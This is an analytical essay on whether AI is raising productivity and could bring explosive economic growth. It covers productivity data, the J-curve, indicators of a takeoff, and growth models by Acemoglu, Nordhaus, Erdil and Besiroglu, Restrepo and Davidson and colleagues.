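| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% |

Productivity growth is almost a percentage point faster than in the 2010s, but about normal for the period since 1947. The current business cycle began three years before ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't explain productivity growth early in the cycle.

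The executives' answers suggest that AI played a small role. Even the 0.29 percent gain they reported over three years is only about 0.1 percentage points a year, or roughly an eighth of the improvement in productivity growth compared with the 2010s. They may have underestimated AI's effect, or AI may have helped much more since they answered in the winter. Anyone who credits AI with most of the improvement has to explain why so few managers noticed its effect.

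Differences between sectors don't settle the matter either. Over the year, output per hour fell slightly in manufacturing but rose 5.0 percent in nonfinancial corporations. That group excludes banks and insurers, so their own use of AI can't explain the rise. Some of the rise may come from companies that supply chips and cloud services, and that part would reflect building AI more than using it.

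Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The share had been falling for years before generative AI, and the surveys show few firms cutting jobs because of it, though one would also expect the share to fall if AI were replacing workers.

Forecasts for the next decade differ even more. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66 percent over ten years. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise annual labor productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points, which would add about 16 percent to productivity over ten years. The two forecasts use slightly different measures of productivity, but that explains little of the gap. Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to automate less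 than 5 percent of tasks in that time, which looks low now that AI can do much more than the models he considered.

### The productivity J-curve

Productivity can also stay flat because firms are still reorganizing. A firm that adopts a general-purpose technology spends time redesigning its work and training its staff. Statisticians count that time as an input but mostly don't count the new way of working as output, so measured productivity dips before it rises. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve.

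Suppose an insurer has 100 employees, each of whom handles 1,000 claims a year. The insurer moves ten of them off claims for two years to redesign the work around AI.

| | People handling claims | Claims per handler | Claims per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Year 1 | 90 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Year 2 | 90 | 1,100 | 990 |
| Year 3 | 100 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

The project looks like a failure after one year and still seems to have achieved nothing after two. In the third year, the insurer more than makes up for the 11,000 claims it had given up.

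McElheran et al. (2025) found evidence of this pattern in Census data on American manufacturers that had adopted industrial AI, such as systems for inspecting products or predicting breakdowns. Adoption lowered productivity and profits at first, especially in older firms, but plants that adopted early went on to grow faster. The faster growth was measured only in plants that survived, and the data end in 2021, before AI chatbots were widely used.

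Office AI may follow a different course. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed American executives and found little sign of job losses overall, though routine clerical work was declining. The May 2026 version, covering 734 executives, attributes a gap between perceived and measured productivity gains to delays in revenue. The researchers also found that the typical firm mostly buys subscriptions and has invested little in new equipment. Cheap subscriptions should cause only a small dip, but relying on them might also mean that most firms haven't started the reorganization that would bring the large gains.

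The J-curve is a risky argument because people can use it to excuse almost any disappointing figure. Productivity may be weak because a firm is investing heavily or because its AI doesn't help. Researchers need to measure the reorganization itself to tell these cases apart. The Census Bureau has begun asking about training and changes to workflows, and Bonney and colleagues found that firms that had integrated AI more broadly performed better, though this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

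Past technologies raised productivity only after long lags. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, electric motors supplied about half of factories' mechanical power by around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. IBM introduced its personal computer in 1981. Six years later, the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Productivity growth picked up only around 1995.

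Counting from ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the gains from AI would arrive in the early 2060s if they lagged by about forty years, as electricity's did, or around 2036 if they lagged by fourteen, as the personal computer's did. These dates depend heavily on the starting point. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began winning image recognition contests, a fourteen-year lag would end in 2026.

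People have also taken up generative AI faster than computers. About 47 percent of American workers used a computer on the job in 1993, twelve years after the IBM PC. Generative AI reached 45 percent in three and a half years. But early adoption means less this time, because an employee can open a chatbot in a browser, whereas somebody had to buy the computer. Redesigning an insurer's claims department still requires its managers to agree on a plan, and the adoption figures don't show that managers now agree faster.

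### Telling slow diffusion from a takeoff

Most of these findings would look the same in the first months of a takeoff. If a lab automated its research tomorrow, the share of retailers using AI would hardly change, programmers would still be the heaviest users, and productivity growth would stay near its long-run average. The data are evidence against a takeoff that has already transformed the economy, but they provide almost no evidence about whether one is starting inside a lab.

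Several measures would separate slow diffusion from a takeoff that had begun to spread.

| Measure | If diffusion stays slow | If a takeoff is reaching the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of firms using AI | Stays close to what firms planned six months earlier | Overtakes their plans repeatedly |
| Work that agents do without help | Grows gradually outside software | Multiplies within a year in many occupations |
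| Time from buying AI to measurable gains | Years, with a dip first | Months, because agents do the reorganizing |
| Productivity where firms need few permits | Rises by a point or two a year | Rises several times as fast as before, for several quarters |
| Job cuts due to AI | Mostly slower hiring of young workers | Spread quickly to experienced workers |

The data on the first measure so far fit slow diffusion. The jobs data mostly do too, though the strongest evidence predates the latest models. The second and third measures would be the most informative because they test whether AI can do its own integration work, but no official survey tracks either one well. By August 2026, agents at OpenAI were already doing about three days of work for every day of human work. A national survey of this ratio at ordinary firms would be more useful than another count of how many firms use AI.

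Productivity statistics would probably be the last to change. The bureau published its revised figures for July to September 2026 in December. If AI went from automating research to superintelligence in six months, statisticians might publish only one or two quarters of data in that time, and would still be revising them.

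## Could cheap information processing bring explosive growth?

Slow adoption of AI only delays its economic effects, but people who expect it usually expect the effects to be modest too. Cowen's guess of an extra half a percentage point of growth a year is typical. Several economic models suggest, however, that an economy that gradually shifts most of its work to computers could eventually grow faster than any economy has before. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubted a quick takeoff, also wrote one of the main reviews of this possibility, *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as world output rising more than 30 percent in a year above its previous peak.

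### How Acemoglu gets a small number

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, which is among the smallest estimates. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, he uses a version of Hulten's theorem to multiply the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to *contra acemoglu on ai*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, he takes about 20 percent of tasks as exposed to AI and 23 percent of those as worth automating, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. A gain of 0.66 percent then implies an average cost saving of about 14 percent on these tasks.

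GDP would grow somewhat more than productivity, because firms would also invest more. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of systems that interpret images, which may be a poor guide to what language models can do cheaply. But even if half of all tasks were exposed, firms automated 60 percent of those, and automation cut the cost of each by 30 percent, productivity would rise by only 9 percent in ten years, or less than one percentage point a year.

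The result also depends on the threshold for counting a job as exposed to AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies Acemoglu's framework to newer studies and counts a job as exposed if AI could automate at least half of its activities, so a job that is 45 percent automatable counts as unexposed.

The method matters more than the inputs, because Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes to an economy that otherwise stays much the same. The critique's main objection is that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but leaves out the most important ones. A calculation of savings on existing tasks doesn't include new products or faster research, for example. His figure is a reasonable, if low, estimate of what AI tools add to today's office work, but a poor guide to an economy where AI does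 most jobs.

### Nordhaus's test

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus argues that whether cheap computing could speed up growth without limit depends on the elasticity of substitution.

Suppose people spend half their money on information, such as software and films, and half on ordinary goods and services, such as food and haircuts. Information then becomes about a thousand times cheaper. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.75, they are complements, and information's share of spending falls to 15 percent. People have all the films they can watch, so they spend the money they save on things like haircuts. If the elasticity is 1.25, people keep shifting their spending toward information as it gets cheaper, and its share rises to 85 percent. A further 10 percent improvement in information processing then adds about 8.5 percent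 to what people can buy, compared with about 1.5 percent when the elasticity is 0.75.

Producers face the same choice between computers and workers. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a simulation in which Nordhaus held labor constant, made capital 10 percent more productive each year, and set the elasticity of substitution between labor and information capital at 1.25. Capital's share of income slowly rose, and growth accelerated even though the rate of innovation stayed constant. Growth accelerates because machines eventually do nearly all the work, so people can use output to buy more machines, each more productive than last year's, without needing more workers.

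Nordhaus looked for signs of this process in economic statistics. According to a summary of his tests in the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, productivity and wage growth were slowing, the capital stock was shrinking relative to output, and the price of capital other than computers was falling only slowly. Capital's share of income and information's share of the capital stock were both rising, but at that pace they would take a century or more to dominate. Nordhaus concluded that "the economic singularity is not near."

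Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates a modified set of tests every month. On July 1, 2026, it reported "no decisive evidence of transformation."

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of all equipment; software's share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
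| Neutral | Growth in output, labor productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to capital along its whole supply chain |

The two strong ratings are less impressive than they sound because the researchers compare each indicator with its level around 2010, not with its earlier trend. An indicator can therefore score highly just by continuing to rise as it did before AI chatbots, and both of these did. Interest rates are more informative because they reflect expectations. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer higher rates. But rates could also have risen because AI companies are borrowing so much.

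The Stanford group dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital is growing relative to output. If machines became productive enough, output could grow faster than the capital stock. The falling ratio of capital to output, which Nordhaus counted as evidence against a singularity, might therefore be a sign of one.

A bigger weakness of his tests is that they measure how well computers have replaced workers so far, and past computers couldn't do whole jobs. The elasticity could jump once computers can, and that jump would be hard to predict from decades of earlier data.

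### Weak links

Even very capable AI might be unable to speed up some tasks. A firm might take 100 days to design a footbridge, spending 90 on calculations, drawings and paperwork and ten on drilling at the site and testing the soil. If AI does the office work ten times as fast, the design takes 19 days, so the firm is 5.3 times as fast overall. If AI does it a hundred times as fast, the design takes about 11 days. Even if the office work took no time, the drilling and testing would still take ten days, so the firm can never be more than ten times as fast.

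A whole economy has more room to adjust, because the people who used to do the paperwork can move to other work. Erdil and Besiroglu model this with the substitution formula used for AI research. They assume that AI makes automated tasks almost free and that society moves all its other resources to the tasks that remain. The table shows how much output would rise.

| Share of tasks automated | If every task needs all the others in fixed amounts | If the elasticity between tasks is 0.5 |
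|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |

With fixed proportions, the tenfold gain at 90 percent automation comes entirely from moving people to the remaining tenth of the tasks. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, plentiful output from the automated tasks also makes up for some of the shortage in the rest, which multiplies total output by another ten.

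A hundredfold rise would count as explosive growth if it happened within about seventeen years. Even over forty years, it would mean growth of 12 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument. If AI supplied only nine times as much input to automated tasks, instead of an almost unlimited amount, output could rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most about 100 million simulated workers. They also don't know how many tasks would resist automation. If a quarter did and the elasticity were a third, output would rise only eightfold, which they think could well prevent explosive growth.

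### Restrepo's economy after full automation

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens if AI can eventually do everything, given enough compute. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy and running logistics, unless the price of that work rises without limit. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, such as hospitality, live performances and possibly academic economics.

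In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work. If they did only some of it, the amount they did would keep growing while the amount people did stayed the same, and the shortage of human work would limit overall growth. It would then be worthwhile to use some of the growing stock of compute to replace the people too.

If all work is bottleneck work, output then follows a simple formula:

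*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

*Q* is compute, *H* is the compute it would take to replicate what people do, and *A* is the output from each unit of compute. Before full automation, compute and human skill multiply each other's value, so a shortage of either limits output. After full automation, their contributions add, so as *Q* grows, *H* becomes negligible by comparison and output grows at the same rate as compute.

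People still earn wages, because compute is scarce and each worker's labor saves some of it. Total wages are higher than before AI, as long as compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. But each person's pay can't exceed the cost of the compute that would replace them, so labor's share of income falls toward zero and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

If compute limits automation, as in the compute forecast, firms first automate the tasks that need the least compute, and wages change gradually. If the limit is instead a lack of better algorithms, a job can lose much of its value as soon as someone finds one that can do the work.

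Restrepo then lets AI do science too. New ideas get harder to find, so science adds less to growth than it otherwise would, and the growth rate of output becomes

growth of compute × (1 + 1/*β*)

where a higher *β* means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. Growth is faster than without automated science but doesn't accelerate forever, so there is no singularity.

Growth could still be explosive without a singularity. Restrepo notes that the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy that implies 1/*β* is about 0.32. With that value, if compute kept growing at its 1980–2007 rate after full automation, output would eventually grow by about 40 percent a year.

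Compute probably couldn't keep growing that fast, though. Computers were a small part of the economy in those years. For physical work, Restrepo defines *Q* as a bundle of compute and energy, and energy use has never grown nearly that fast. If *Q* grew by 5 percent a year, output would grow by about 6.6 percent. We can't use the model to determine how fast a fully automated economy would grow, because Restrepo assumes a growth rate for compute instead of explaining it.

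### When output buys more compute

That assumption is also why his model has no singularity. In a real economy, higher output would pay for more chips and power plants, which would raise output again. Cunningham and colleagues add that higher output can also pay for collecting data, which might relieve another bottleneck.

Erdil and Besiroglu's main argument for explosive growth relies on this loop. Once AI can replace workers, investment can increase every important input, including labor. It can also fund more research, which makes all the inputs more productive. By the same US estimate, doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Growth then accelerates as long as doubling all the physical inputs raises output by more than about 60 percent. Economists usually expect output to rise by 100 percent, since one could build a second copy of every factory and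 office.

Land and energy could limit growth because the Earth's supply of both is finite. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that output could still grow at least a hundredfold within these limits. The sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use, and cities and other built-up areas cover less than 2 percent of habitable land.

They make a separate argument that needs no new technology at all. People invest in ordinary capital and in hardware for AI workers, each as productive as an average American worker. If *s* is the share of output that people save, growth exceeds 30 percent a year when the hardware for one AI worker costs less than

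$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

If AI software were as efficient as a human brain, the cost per worker would be about $15,000 at 2023 prices, based on their best guess about the brain's computing power. A savings rate of 20 percent, which is ordinary for a rich country, would then be enough. But if the brain does ten times as much computation, which some estimates allow, the cost would be $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produced. Chips have become cheaper for a given performance since 2023, but the calculation leaves out robots, and a single industrial welding robot cost around $100,000. It also ignores the effect of demand on chip prices, which could be large, judging by the rise in rents in 2026.

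Construction time seems to me a more serious problem than land or sunlight.

At 30 percent growth, the world economy would more than triple in the four to five years it takes to build one advanced chip factory. China's economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year and occasionally reached 15 percent. Explosive growth would require the whole world to grow at twice that peak rate. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that AI would help with construction, and that investment delays of a few years lower the growth rate only slightly in their model. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at "about even."

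*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this investment loop with the loop inside AI research. In the model, progress in one field also helps research in others. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, which then run more software research. Growth becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

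Loops that are too weak alone can be strong enough together. Suppose returns to research are 0.7, so a software explosion would fizzle with fixed chips. A 1 percent gain in efficiency provides 1 percent more AI research, which raises efficiency by only another 0.7 percent. Now suppose the same gain also raises output and improves chip design, so that labs end up with 0.5 percent more compute. Research then rises by 1.5 percent and efficiency by 1.05 percent, which is just enough for progress to accelerate. (The 0.5 percent is invented.)

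In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. The simulation reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

No real economy can reach infinite output, so the six years are best read as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model to describe. The result also depends on AI being used outside the lab. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, their account for general readers, says the wider economy gets the boost if abundant intelligence "is deployed throughout the economy." Narayanan and Kapoor expect that deployment to be slow. Still, 5 percent is a low threshold, and it weakens the argument that slow adoption outside the labs would be enough to keep growth modest.

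### Ordinary work or AI research

Some people expect most of AI's economic value to come from automating ordinary work, and less from automating AI research. Erdil and Besiroglu's startup, Mechanize, is based on this view.

The US estimate in their review supports this. It implies that ten times as much research would eventually only about double productivity, whereas ten times as many workers, machines and buildings would produce about ten times as much. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reach a similar conclusion from a review of growth models. They conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can build more machines, would "dramatically raise the growth rate" by itself, but they are less confident that automating research alone would do so.

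More workers don't automatically make each person richer. Ten times as many barbers would be of little use to people who already get a haircut every month. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that explosive growth would be considerably harder if AI couldn't speed up research, because people would need better goods as well as more of them. But they point out that giving everyone in a country the living standard of its richest residents would multiply its output many times over without any new inventions.

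On this view, slow diffusion could still transform the economy, as long as it eventually reached physical work as well as office work, but the growth might come very late. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of all of today's tasks each year, with the table's assumptions and an elasticity of 0.5. Automation would add about 2 percent to output in the first year and 4 percent in a year fifty years later. Growth would pass 20 percent a year only after about ninety years, when few unautomated tasks were left to limit it.

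If AI took over 5 percent of today's tasks each year, growth would start at about 11 percent and pass 30 percent in the thirteenth year. But if automation stopped at half of all tasks, perhaps because robots stayed expensive or laws required people to do the rest, output would quadruple and then this source of growth would end.
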